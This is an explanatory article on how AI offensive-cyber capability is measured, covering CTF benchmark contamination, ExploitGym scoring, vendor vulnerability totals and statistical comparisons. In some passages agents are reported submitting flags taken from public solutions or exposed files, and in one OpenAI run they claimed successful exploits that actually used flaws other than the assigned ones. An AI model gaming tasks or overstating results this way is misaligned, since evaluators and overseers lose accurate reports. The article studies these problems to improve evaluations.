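The effect also varies by benchmark. The correlation was 0.88 on Cybench and −0.06 on challenges from Hack The Box, a hacking practice site. But Cybench had the largest share of unsupported flags, at 31.0%. Rankings can stay fairly consistent despite many unsupported flags if those flags are spread evenly across models. When scores are close together, even a slightly uneven correction can change the rankings.

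The execution-backed standard is strict, because deriving a flag by reasoning is a real skill in cryptography, and reading an exposed flag may be the intended solution to a beginner's challenge. Security researchers rechecked 92 cases and agreed with 93.5% of the execution-backed labels, but with only 86.7% of the labels for flags that appeared without a demonstrated attack. So the share of flags that models earned is probably higher than 72.9%. Adding the accepted derivations raises that figure to 83.8%.

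Milner and colleagues also cite CTFusion, a benchmark that tests agents on live competition challenges. Agents scored 14.4% on an older public set and 6.3% on live challenges. Web search raised one agent's score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of the flags it submitted came from public solutions. Neither difference measures contamination alone, because the live challenges may have been harder and web search also helps agents solve challenges without copying solutions.

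### The right flag from the wrong flaw

Even when an agent carries out an attack, it may not be the attack the test is meant to measure. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) checks for this in its scoring. Each task gives the agent a program's source code, a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent must use these to build an attack that runs code it has no right to run, which lets it read the flag. An attempt succeeds only if the agent gets the flag and a second AI agent judges from the record that the attack used the specified flaw.

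The researchers gave each model one attempt per task, with a limit of two hours. The difference between flags and successes was large for some models:

| Model | Flags captured | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 |

Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 16 flags but by 37 successes. GLM-5.1 has more flags than Claude Opus 4.7 but fewer successes. Opus 4.6 has twice as many flags as Gemini 3.1 Pro but only three more successes.

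Capturing the discarded flags still took skill. Most often, the agent found a more powerful flaw near the specified one and switched to it. Less often, it decided that the specified flaw was unusable and searched the program for another. A software owner who wants to know whether a model can break in at all would learn more from the flags column. The successes column is better for judging how dangerous a particular flaw is, and it compares every model on the same task.

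Mythos Preview's lead also depends on some unequal treatment. It received a file of instructions that the other models didn't get. Anthropic carried out the runs on Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and the only judge for those runs was an agent based on Opus 4.6. For the other models, two judges from different companies scored every flag, and people settled the judges' disagreements.

The researchers checked the judges against human labels on 58 attempts. The Claude judge accepted two of the 28 attempts it should have rejected, both of which attacked through an unrelated flaw. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrong, which is too few to remove its lead. The effect of the extra instructions is harder to estimate. Mythos Preview also doesn't lead in every kind of software. On flaws in the Linux kernel, it had 12 successes and GPT-5.5 had 22.

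### Rewriting the challenge

A model may also solve a public challenge because it recognises familiar code, without having memorised the flag. Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues tested this in *Capture the Flags* (February 2026) by rewriting challenges so that they looked different but had the same solution. They used a program to produce 23 new versions of each of 16 Python challenges from Cybench and InterCode, and confirmed that the known solution still worked on every version. They then tested 13 configurations of nine models, running four of the models at two reasoning settings. Each configuration attempted each version five times, with a limit of 200,000 tokens per attempt.

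The average success rates for some of the rewrites were:

| Change to the code | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| New names for variables, functions and classes | 97.3% |
| Added comments | 97.0% |
| Added loops that do nothing | 88.5% |
| Added loops, conditions, functions and comments together | 64.0% |
| New names and all these additions | 55.7% |
| Encrypted text and compressed code | 28.4% |

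Changing the names had almost no effect, so the models weren't relying on familiar ones. They probably weren't reciting memorised flags either, because a memorised flag would have worked just as well on the compressed versions.

Reaching the token limit caused 97.9% of the failures, and submitting wrong flags caused only 1.1%. With the additions combined, the models used almost twice as many commands as on the original code, mostly to search for the parts that mattered. They might have found many of the missing flags with a higher token limit, so the fall from 98.0% to 64.0% shows that the challenges took more tokens to solve, but not that the models misunderstood them.

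The original challenges barely distinguished the models, because almost every attempt succeeded. Across all versions, Gemini 3 Pro came clearly first and Mistral's Magistral clearly last. From second to twelfth place, each configuration's 90% confidence interval overlapped with the next one's, so the order of adjacent configurations in the middle of the table could be due to chance.

The researchers chose challenges that earlier models could already solve, so their result may not hold for harder ones. Three of the challenges stayed easy no matter how much the code changed, because the model only had to run the supplied program. The researchers suggest removing such tasks from evaluations of current models.

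### Saturation and attainable ceilings

A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so close to the attainable maximum that the benchmark no longer separates models. That maximum can be well below 100% if some tasks are faulty or impossible.

CyberGym went from hard to nearly saturated in about a year. Providers mostly publish results for its Level 1, which supplies a description of each flaw. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, an article by the security company depthfirst, puts the best single model at 17.9% when the benchmark came out in June 2025. Several companies now claim more than 90%. According to depthfirst, some of the remaining failures aren't the models' fault. For example, the description may not match the developers' patch, or the harness may impose a limit unrelated to the flaw. depthfirst isn't a neutral judge, because it has built its own alternative to CyberGym.

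Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, so it treats 95% as the maximum score. It suspects the real maximum is lower, because the prompt doesn't make clear that only the described flaw counts. Leading models can crash almost every program, so many of their remaining failures are probably crashes from a different flaw.

A small gap at the top of such a benchmark is weak evidence. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) gives GPT-5.5-Cyber a CyberGym score of 85.6%, which Neowin compared with 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5. The 1.8-point gap amounts to about 27 of the 1,507 tasks.

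The tasks are a sample of the flaws that the benchmark could have included, and a different sample would have given somewhat different scores. For a score p on n tasks, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), which is about 0.90 points for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 0.95 for Mythos 5. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.90² + 0.95²), or 1.3 points. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.8 to 4.4 points, so the data would be compatible with no difference between the models.

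However, the two models faced the same tasks, so their results aren't independent. Whether the gap is statistically significant depends on d, the number of tasks that only one of the models solved. The gap is significant at the usual 5% level if 27/√d is greater than 1.96, which requires d to be below about 190. If their failures were unrelated, two models with these scores would disagree on about 390 tasks. The real number is probably lower, because hard tasks tend to be hard for every model, but only task-by-task results would show whether it is below 190.

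The vague descriptions, which affect about 75 tasks, also add some uncertainty. If each model had a 50% chance of solving each of these tasks, luck would typically shift the gap by only 0.4 points. The vague descriptions could explain the whole gap only if GPT-5.5-Cyber solved 27 more of the 75 than Mythos 5 because of them, perhaps by guessing the intended flaw more often. That is possible but unlikely, so sampling error is the bigger problem. Any difference in harness or token budget would add further uncertainty.

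The highest achievable score on ExploitGym is much lower, because only an estimated 60–70% of its flaws let an attacker run code in the default setting, where standard security protections are off. The exact share is unknown because the benchmark's creators don't have a working exploit for every task. A model that correctly gives up on an unusable flaw scores zero, just like a model that overlooks a usable one. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 often stopped early because it had judged the flaw unusable, which helps explain why it did worse than the older Opus 4.6.

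Epoch AI treats the midpoint, 65%, as a perfect score. On that scale, GPT-6 Cyber's score rises from 48.5% to 75%, and that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, rises from 32.1% to 49%. If the ceiling were 60% or 70% instead, GPT-6 Cyber's adjusted score would be 81% or 69%. The model would then be failing on between a fifth and a third of the usable flaws, compared with about half based on the raw score.

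Dividing both scores by the same ceiling can't change which model ranks higher. But GPT-6 Cyber scored 16.4 points higher than its predecessor, and another gain of that size would bring the score to almost exactly 65%. If later scores then stopped rising, the cause might be the benchmark's ceiling rather than the models.

The 65% ceiling may not apply to OpenAI's results, though, because OpenAI now uses its own implementation of ExploitGym. If that version leaves some security protections on, the ceiling is lower. When Wang and colleagues reran successful attempts with standard protections enabled, Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. If OpenAI removed unusable flaws, the ceiling is higher. If OpenAI counts every captured flag, 65% isn't a ceiling, because a model can capture the flag through a different flaw.

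The published numbers don't show which rule OpenAI uses. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 captured flags on 23.4% of tasks, but they counted only 13.4% as successes. OpenAI reported 25.95% for the same model in June, which is much closer to the flag rate. But OpenAI may have allowed more time or used a better harness, and Help Net Security's description of the test as exploiting "a specified vulnerability" suggests the stricter rule.

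The 48.5% figure is also slightly odd, because 435 successes out of 898 tasks would round to 48.4% and 436 to 48.6%. OpenAI may have averaged several runs, used a different number of tasks, or truncated the figure instead of rounding it. Until OpenAI publishes its task list and scoring rule, the adjusted score of 75% is only a conditional estimate.

### When a few points decide a ranking

One reply to these concerns is that contamination moves scores by only a few points, and some of the evidence supports it. Memory and lookup accounted for just 17 of the 1,056 flags that Milner and colleagues traced, and CAISI found few successful cases. Whether a few points matter depends on how evenly they are spread and how close the models are. If shortcuts add a points to one model's score and b points to another's, then:

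observed gap = true gap + (a − b)

If every model's score is inflated equally, the gaps between the scores don't change. In the flag-tracing study, requiring an executed attack lowered the models' scores by amounts that differed by at most 5.2 points. An overall lead of more than 5.2 points would have survived that correction, but a smaller one might not have. On ExploitGym, counting flags from unintended flaws would add 10.0 points to GPT-5.5's score and 7.7 to Mythos Preview's, shrinking Mythos Preview's lead from 4.1 points to 1.8.

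Looked-up solutions inflate a score more when a benchmark has fewer tasks. If a model looked up the solution to one task in every attempt, its score would rise by 2.9 points on the 35 Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran, but by less than 0.1 on CyberGym, which has far more tasks.

Contamination of this size is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the 16 points between GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-5.6-Cyber. It matters more when the top systems score close to the attainable maximum. If several systems score above 90% and the maximum is about 95%, the real differences between them can't be much larger than five points, so a few points of contamination can decide which one ranks first.

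## What vulnerability totals count

A model can't look up a flaw that nobody has reported, so searches of real software avoid one weakness of public benchmarks. But unlike benchmarks, these searches have no fixed list of tasks or scoring rule, so each provider decides what to count.

In most searches, the model first lists candidate findings, which are suspected flaws that nobody has checked. A checker then tries to reproduce them, and those it judges real become confirmed findings. The provider reports some findings to the software's maintainers, who may reply, fix the flaw and publish a notice. A provider can call the number at any of these stages "vulnerabilities found". At Anthropic, candidates outnumber fixes 60 to 1.

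### Anthropic's dashboard

Anthropic publishes a count for each stage. The figures below are from 2 November 2026 and cover a year of searching open-source software with Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates listed by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
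| Reported to maintainers directly by Anthropic | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Six firms engaged by Anthropic review the candidates. They reproduce each one, decide whether the bug is real, rate its severity and write a report for the maintainer. By November they had reviewed about one in six. Anthropic says this human review limits the speed of the whole process, so the number of confirmed findings depends on the number of reviewers as well as on the models.

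Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reported findings (63%) straight to maintainers without the outside check, so the reported findings are not a subset of the 6,009 confirmed ones. In some cases, it did so because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. It warns that this group may include false positives. Of the confirmed findings, 4,147 had not gone to maintainers through the reviewed route. Anthropic says limited capacity has delayed many reports, though some of these findings may be bugs that others had already reported.

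An acknowledgement means only that the maintainer replied. A patch is better evidence that a bug was real, and Anthropic calls patches a more reliable measure of impact than confirmed findings. But patches arrive late, and many open-source projects have few people to write them. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written more than 90% of the code added in a year.

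The 629 patches amount to 12% of the reported findings. That share could be low because many reports were wrong or because maintainers were busy. The count also doesn't separate patches for reviewed findings from patches for unreviewed ones. If all the patches were for reviewed findings, maintainers would have fixed 34% of those.

### What the 94.2% confirmation rate covers

The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. That rate may not hold for all 37,966 candidates, because Anthropic prioritises critical and high-severity findings, so the firms did not review a random sample. Severe flaws may be easier to confirm, for example because they crash the program in an obvious way, or harder, because they depend on a long series of steps. Applying the rate to every candidate would give about 35,800 real bugs, but this estimate could be too high or too low.

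The firms haven't reviewed 31,590 of the candidates, so the number of real bugs could be anywhere from 6,009 to 37,599. If half of the unreviewed candidates were real, the total would be about 21,800. Some candidates may also be duplicates, which would reduce the number of separate bugs.

The rate can also differ greatly between codebases. In curl's unusually clean code, only one of Mythos Preview's five findings was a real vulnerability. If each finding had a 94.2% chance of being real, a result that poor would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. However, curl's developers may have applied a stricter standard than the outside firms. A project can accept that a bug exists but deny that it is a security flaw.

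Anthropic counts a bug as "confirmed" even if it is neither new nor dangerous. The 6,009 confirmed findings include bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, perhaps because normal use never reaches the faulty code. Anthropic counts both because the outside firms can tell whether a bug exists but not what the maintainer will do about it. The firms can also make mistakes, so some confirmed findings may not be real bugs.

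### The dispute over "thousands"

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities. Critics objected that people had reviewed only 198 reports. The security company VulnCheck found few CVE records that it could trace to Anthropic's work.

The 198 reviewed reports may not have been typical of the thousands that nobody had reviewed. That is a more serious concern than the sample's size, since a random sample of 198 would have let the reviewers estimate the share of real flaws to within about seven percentage points.

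The shortage of CVE records was also weak evidence against the claim, because records can take months to appear. Even in November, when outside firms had confirmed about 6,000 findings, Anthropic's programme had produced only 230 CVE records, and its public list showed 95 of them. Anthropic withholds the others until the deadline for a fix passes or the authority that assigned the record publishes it. VulnCheck's search did show that outsiders couldn't yet verify the claim, which was a fair criticism of the announcement.

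The November figures show that Claude models have found thousands of real bugs, unless the outside firms were badly wrong. But the 6,009 confirmed findings cover all severity levels, several models and almost seven months of searching after the announcement, so they don't establish that Mythos Preview alone had found thousands of high-severity flaws by April.

### OpenAI's changing units

OpenAI has counted different things at different times in its vulnerability totals. In March 2026 it released Codex Security, a tool that searches code for flaws and proposes fixes. OpenAI reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, with 14 CVE records. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Rolls Out Codex Security Vulnerability Scanner*, the tool had examined 1.2 million commits (recorded sets of changes to a codebase) over 30 days.

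These findings were at an early stage of the pipeline, and the tool assigned the severity ratings itself. There was about one CVE record for every 800 findings, but that ratio doesn't measure accuracy. The tool's early users included companies such as Netgear, and even serious flaws in a company's internal code often get no public record.

By June, OpenAI was counting fixes. Codex Security had scanned more than 30 million commits in over 30,000 codebases. Human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and the system had automatically judged over 500,000 to be fixed. Of these two counts, the announcement's graphic shows only the automated one, labeled "Fixed findings".

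An automatic judgement of this kind can be wrong even if the code has changed. The original finding may have been a false alarm in code that a developer later rewrote for another reason, or the fix may be incomplete. The June total also isn't limited to critical and high-severity findings, so it isn't a count of the same thing as the March total. It is about 44 times as large, but the tool had scanned 25 times as many commits.

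A comparison with Anthropic would be even more misleading. Anthropic's total is 629 patches released by the maintainers of open-source projects, while OpenAI's, which is almost 800 times as large, is 500,000 automatic judgements by a tool about findings in its users' code.

In August, OpenAI announced results for GPT-5.6-Cyber in another unit. The Hacker News (2026) reported more than 400 vulnerabilities that could lead to privilege escalation in a "popular operating system kernel". The kernel is the core of an operating system, and privilege escalation means gaining rights that an account shouldn't have. The same announcement included a flaw in the JavaScript engine V8 (CVE-2026-15903), which Google had patched in July. Outsiders can look up the V8 flaw, but they can't check the 400 because OpenAI didn't name the kernel.

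### One Linux run, several totals

OpenAI gave much more detail about a search of the Linux kernel in October 2026. The model was a then unreleased cyber model, which OpenAI introduced in November as GPT-6 Cyber. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the steps:

1. AI agents selected the parts of the kernel that matter for security and that users with few privileges can reach. This left about 7% of the code.
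2. A second group of agents searched that code and listed 2,308 candidates within 12 hours.
3. Other agents tried to trigger each candidate in an isolated virtual machine. They reproduced 1,724 of them, or 74.7%, in 30 hours.
4. Agents tried to exploit the most promising flaws on machines with standard protections switched on. They produced 1,169 working exploits that gave an ordinary user full control, known as root access.
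5. OpenAI grouped the exploits that used the same flaw, which left 948 distinct vulnerabilities.

The agents also wrote patches, and OpenAI's researchers review each exploit, patch and severity rating before reporting a flaw. In an earlier run, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but reviewers found that 20 of those exploits gained root access through an unknown flaw instead of the assigned one. OpenAI then tightened the instructions and added an independent check for this mistake.

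OpenAI's 74.7% and Anthropic's 94.2% measure different things. OpenAI's agents reproduced 74.7% of all candidates in the run by triggering the flaw, while Anthropic's outside firms confirmed 94.2% of a selected group of candidates that people examined. A failure to reproduce a flaw also doesn't prove that the model was wrong. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, incorrect analysis by the model accounted for 3% of the findings that the agents couldn't reproduce.

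News headlines reported different stages of this run. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、新型サイバーAI「GPT-6 Cyber」公開 Linuxの脆弱性1724件を発見* (2026) reported that the model had found 1,724 vulnerabilities. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* used "thousands" in its headline and "hundreds" in its first sentence. TechRadar wrote that the model had "found and patched" nearly 1,000 flaws. OpenAI had generated patches for 948, but only 61 of the flaws had a fix in the official kernel by the end of the ten-day scan and analysis.

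Four figures from the run have circulated widely: 1,724 flaws reproduced, 948 exploited, 588 previously unknown and 304 disclosed as critical. The first two have better evidence. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* gives the 948, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement of the 1,724. ITPro reports 1,726, which is probably an error, because only 1,724 matches the reported 74.7% rate.

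The other two figures come from press coverage of the model's release. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* gives both, and Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* also gives the 588 figure. Both articles repeat OpenAI's claims, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm that the flaws were new.

The figure of 588 fits the published details. By the end of the analysis, the official kernel had fixes for 61 of the 948 flaws, and people were publicly reporting or discussing another 299. Subtracting both groups leaves 588. If OpenAI calculated the figure this way, "previously unknown" means that a flaw was neither fixed nor under public discussion when the analysis ended, though someone could still have known about it privately. OpenAI would also have treated 38% of the exploited flaws as already known.

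The word "critical" is also ambiguous. The International Business Times headline refers to "588 Unknown Linux Flaws, Rated Critical", but in the article OpenAI gives that rating to the model, on its scale of dangerous capabilities. According to the article, OpenAI also disclosed 304 critical findings to the maintainers. That figure counts reports at one level of severity, so it doesn't show how many of the 588 unknown flaws are critical.

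The apparent cost also depends on which stage is counted. The run cost $1,213,430 in API credits, or $526 per candidate, $704 per reproduced flaw, $1,279 per exploited flaw and $2,064 per previously unknown flaw. These figures exclude the wages of the researchers who reviewed the results.

### The totals side by side

Google has reported 1,072 fixes in Chrome. Google develops Chrome and can repair a flaw without waiting for an outside maintainer, so its count of fixes will grow faster than that of a provider that searches other people's software. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, has reported tens of thousands of findings and 12 CVE records. As with Codex Security, the gap could reflect unconfirmed findings, private code or slow publication.

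| Provider | Total | Stage | Target | Checker | Period | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6,009 | Confirmed | Open-source software | Six outside firms | Year to November 2026 | – |
| Anthropic | 5,087 | Reported | 680 open-source projects | Outside firms for 1,862, no outside check for 3,225 | Year to November 2026 | – |
| Anthropic | 629 | Patched | Open-source software | Maintainers | Year to November 2026 | – |
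| OpenAI | 11,353 | Rated critical or high | 1.2 million commits | Codex Security itself | 30 days to March 2026 | – |
| OpenAI | Over 500,000 | Judged fixed | Over 30,000 codebases | Automatic | March to June 2026 | – |
| OpenAI | 1,724 | Reproduced | 7% of the Linux kernel | AI agents | 30 hours in October 2026 | Part of $1.21 million |
| OpenAI | 948 | Exploited | 7% of the Linux kernel | AI agents, with human review before reporting | October 2026 | $1.21 million for the run |
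| Google | 1,072 | Fixed | Chrome | Google | – | – |
| Mandiant | Tens of thousands | Findings, with 12 CVE records | – | – | – | – |

Some programmes have people check every finding before reporting it to maintainers. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) introduced one in which security engineers review findings for open-source projects. OpenAI says the scheme produced hundreds of issues for review and dozens of accepted patches in its first five days. Those totals are far smaller than 500,000, but they come from a later stage, and maintainers spend much less time per real flaw.

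### Who rates severity and who issues a record

Providers often count only serious flaws, so it matters who rates them. Codex Security rated its own findings in March. For the Linux run, agents proposed ratings and OpenAI's researchers reviewed them. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated the 81 flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found in the browser as high-severity. The Firefox ratings are the most convincing of these because Mozilla knows its own code and has no obvious interest in making an AI model look good.

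Anthropic records up to three severity ratings for each finding, from Claude, the outside firm and the maintainer. Its dashboard can show all findings that at least one chosen source rated as severe, which produces a larger total than any single rater would. For example, if Claude rated 60 findings as high, a firm rated 50 as high and 40 findings were on both lists, the total would be 70.

Severity scores are partly standardised. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores each flaw from 0 to 10 based on factors such as whether an attacker needs an account and how much damage an attack could do. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. The V8 flaw that The Hacker News described has a score of 8.8. A single different judgement about how an attack works could make such a flaw critical, so small disagreements can change the total number of "critical"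 flaws.

People also decide when to issue CVE records, so a count of them is less objective than it may seem. Anthropic lets each maintainer decide whether to publish an advisory. Of the 680 projects in the programme, three account for 37 of the 95 CVE records on Anthropic's public list: wolfSSL, the remote-desktop software FreeRDP and the office suite LibreOffice. These three may have had unusually many flaws, but their maintainers may also have fixed and published them faster than others did.

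Records also don't match flaws one to one. Anthropic's programme has produced 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub Security Advisories, which are notices published on the code-hosting site. The combined total of 733 counts some findings twice. For example, one flaw in the network analysis program Wireshark has both a CVE record and a GitHub advisory. At least four findings have two CVE records each, including one in the operating system FreeBSD whose title names two separate faults.

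A CVE record also doesn't mean that a flaw is serious, since eight of the 95 public records are for low-severity flaws. But a record does give outsiders a specific claim about a specific program, which a total of unnamed findings doesn't.

### Earlier searches and the choice of target

A codebase has a limited number of flaws that current models can find, and repairing those found in one search leaves fewer for the next model. For example, an earlier search of Firefox with Mythos Preview found 271 flaws. GPT-6 Cyber later found 81 high-severity flaws. By then, Mozilla had hardened the browser further "with multiple generations of frontier models", according to its engineer Brian Grinstead, quoted by Help Net Security.

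Mythos Preview's larger total doesn't show that it is better at finding flaws in Firefox, because it searched first. Suppose Firefox had contained 400 flaws that both models could find. If the first model found 271 and Mozilla fixed them all, 129 would remain. A second model that found 81 of those would have found 63%, close to the first model's 68%. If the second model had gone first, it might have found just as many.

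Real searches are harder to compare because developers add new code between them, and new code brings new flaws. The remaining flaws are also likely to be harder to find than the ones that earlier models caught. And the 81 includes only flaws that Mozilla rated high, so it leaves out any lower-rated flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found. Most of these complications make 81 look more impressive, but they aren't enough to calculate which model is stronger.

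The 81 flaws show that the earlier searches were incomplete. A total from a heavily searched codebase is better evidence of new ability than an equal total from neglected software. The single flaw in curl is harder to interpret, because Mythos Preview may have missed others or there may have been almost nothing left to find.

The total depends partly on which code is searched. OpenAI picked a kernel with more than 40 million lines of code, then told its agents to look for the parts that ordinary users could attack. ENTER.CO's *OpenAI* reports that the agents selected 2.8 million lines in 5,034 targets. The 948 exploited flaws work out to about one for every 3,000 of those lines. Applying that rate to the whole kernel would give more than 13,000 flaws, but this has the same fault as extending Anthropic's confirmation rate, because the agents chose that 7% of the code for being more exposed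 to attack than the rest.

Anthropic spread its reports much more thinly, averaging 7.5 per project, while OpenAI concentrated on one project with a large developer community. A provider can reach a large total by searching many small projects that have had little scrutiny, or demonstrate skill by picking a single hardened target. Both approaches may be equally useful to defenders, but the totals are weak evidence of which provider has the stronger model.

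### Why more recorded flaws may not mean a better model

A model usually finds more flaws when its users spend more on searching, because they can cover more code, run the model several times and pay people to check more candidate flaws. For example, OpenAI's count of exploited Linux flaws rose from 166 in July to 948 in October, but its spending also more than doubled.

Counts made by outsiders, such as Epoch AI's series of CVE records for serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations, have the same problem. The series has an advantage over the providers' own totals because the providers don't choose what goes into it, but it can't isolate the effect of Mythos Preview because spending rose along with the number of records.

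Suppose an organisation found 100 serious flaws a year on a budget of $1 million, then 300 a year with a new model and a budget of $4 million. If the old model would have found 250 with the larger budget, the new model accounts for only 50 of the extra 200 flaws. But if the old model had already found almost everything it could, the extra money might have raised its total only to 120, and the new model would account for 180. The recorded totals are the same in both cases, so separating the effect of the model from that of the budget would require running the old model with the new budget or the new model with the old budget.

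Monthly vulnerability disclosures are also rising across the software industry, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to figures from Google's threat intelligence group cited by The Indian Express. Some of the increase at the 21 organisations may therefore be part of a wider trend, driven by many models, larger security budgets and greater willingness to publish. The wider trend can't simply be subtracted from the organisations' increase, though, because Mythos Preview may have contributed to both.

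## Experiments in which models search the same code

The number of vulnerabilities a provider reports depends on the software searched as well as the model's skill, so a comparison is fairer when the models search the same code. On 18 November 2026, the software security company Echo published such a comparison. It had Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 search the same two Java libraries and one JavaScript package. Echo ran all three models in its own harness and applied the same checks to their findings.

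The three models mostly reported different issues. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they listed 121 distinct potential issues, of which 100 were each reported by only one model, 20 by two and one by all three.

Those issues came from 446 findings produced by the nine runs (three models on three packages). A clean-up reduced the findings to 152, of which the models had rated 74 as high or critical. After setting duplicates aside, Echo tested 55 by having software try to demonstrate each flaw, and 42 passed.

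| | Claude Mythos 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings that passed validation | 25 | 8 | 9 |
| Time for three searches | 198 minutes | 24 minutes | 174 minutes |
| Cost of three searches | $303 | $30 | $22 |
| Cost per pass | $12.12 | $3.75 | $2.44 |

Mythos 5.1 has by far the most passes, but it used far more time and money. Sol could have repeated its three searches eight times in the time Mythos took, or ten times for the same money. Those repeats might have closed the gap or found the same eight flaws again. The costs reflect Echo's terms of access, so another buyer could pay different amounts.

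The ranking varies by package. On one of the two Java libraries, Sol had six of the seven passes, so Mythos had at most one. On the other, GLM-5.3 found six validated issues that the other two models missed.

Severity ratings also affect the passes, because Echo tested only findings rated high or critical. A model that gives higher ratings gets more of its findings tested. Mythos 5.1 found one previously known flaw but rated it medium, so Echo didn't test it. The models also disagreed about an issue in the JavaScript package, which has more than 350 million downloads a month. GLM-5.3 rated it critical, Mythos rated it high, and Sol treated it as documented behaviour. Echo's automated validation rated it low.

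Echo warns that the 42 passes may include duplicates, since it could credit the same flaw to more than one model. The maintainers haven't confirmed the flaws, and Echo is withholding the package names until it has notified them, so outsiders can't yet repeat the test. Echo also has a commercial interest in how people read the result. Its researcher Yuval Saggie called the search for the best model "the wrong question", because a defender using one model may miss a flaw that an attacker finds with another.

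### How chance can produce low overlap

Each model searched each package only once, and a single model's reports vary from one run to the next, so the low overlap doesn't show that the models are good at finding different flaws.

Suppose one model searches the same code three times, and on each run it has a one-in-six chance of reporting any given issue. The probabilities that an issue turns up in exactly one, two or three runs are:

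- one run: 3 × (1/6) × (5/6)² = 75/216
- two runs: 3 × (1/6)² × (5/6) = 15/216
- three runs: (1/6)³ = 1/216

The numbers of issues found in one, two and all three runs are therefore in the ratio 75:15:1. Out of 121 reported issues, about 100 would appear in one run, 20 in two and one in all three, which is almost exactly what Echo found with three different models.

This doesn't show that Echo's models are interchangeable, and the results for single packages suggest that they aren't. If each of the seven passes on the first Java library had been equally likely to come from any of the models, one model would have produced six or more of them only about 2% of the time. But passes from the same run aren't independent, because a model that happens to examine one badly written component closely may find several related flaws there. Running each model again would help to show whether the gap comes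 from the models or from chance differences between runs. If two Mythos runs overlapped much more than a Mythos run and a Sol run, the gap would come from the models.

An older experiment shows how much a single model's results can vary between runs. In 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan tested models on a known flaw in the Linux kernel's file-sharing server. Heelan explains in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* that the flaw isn't trivial. The model has to notice that the code can use a piece of memory after freeing it, and work out how an attacker could trigger this. In 100 runs per model, OpenAI's o3 found the flaw 8 times, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 3 times and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never, according to Beebom's *OpenAI’s o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel*.

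At those rates, if o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each ran once, both would miss the flaw 89% of the time. In cases where at least one found it, both would find it only 2% of the time. Even for two runs of o3, that figure would be only 4%. With 100 runs each, the difference between 8 and 3 successful runs could still be due to chance, though the difference between 8 and 0 probably isn't.

The same caution applies to SRLabs' *Beyond Fable*, which compares four models on two codebases. Together the models found flaws in 53 categories, and no single model covered them all. SRLabs associates each model with a different strength, such as architectural reasoning for Claude and tracing data flow for GLM-5. It recommends using another model, even a much smaller one, as a "second opinion". But a second run of the same model would usually add findings too, so the advice to switch holds only if a different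 model adds more than a repeat run.

### Estimating the flaws that both searches missed

The overlap between two searches can also give a rough estimate of how many flaws neither has found. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see how many marked fish appear in the next catch. For software, if two searches confirm n1 and n2 flaws, and m flaws appear in both, the estimated total is:

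N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose two models confirm 60 and 40 flaws in the same program, with 5 in common. The second model found 5 of the first model's 60, or one in twelve. If it found one in twelve of all the flaws in the program, the program has about 480 flaws (40 × 12). The two models found 95 different flaws between them, so about 385 remain unfound.

If the models had 30 flaws in common instead, the estimated total would be 80, and they would have found 70 of them. The published totals would still be 60 and 40, so a software owner who saw only those couldn't tell whether the models had found a fifth of the flaws or almost nine-tenths.

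The estimate is unstable when the overlap is small. With three shared flaws instead of five, it would rise to 800, and with eight it would fall to 300. It also depends on several assumptions that often fail for software.

The most doubtful assumption is that every flaw is equally easy to find. Say a program has 50 easy flaws, which each search finds 80% of the time, and 1,000 hard ones, which each search finds 1% of the time. Two searches would find about 50 flaws each, with about 32 in common. The formula would then estimate a total of about 78 flaws, but the program contains 1,050. The program looks almost fully searched because both searches find many of the same easy flaws.

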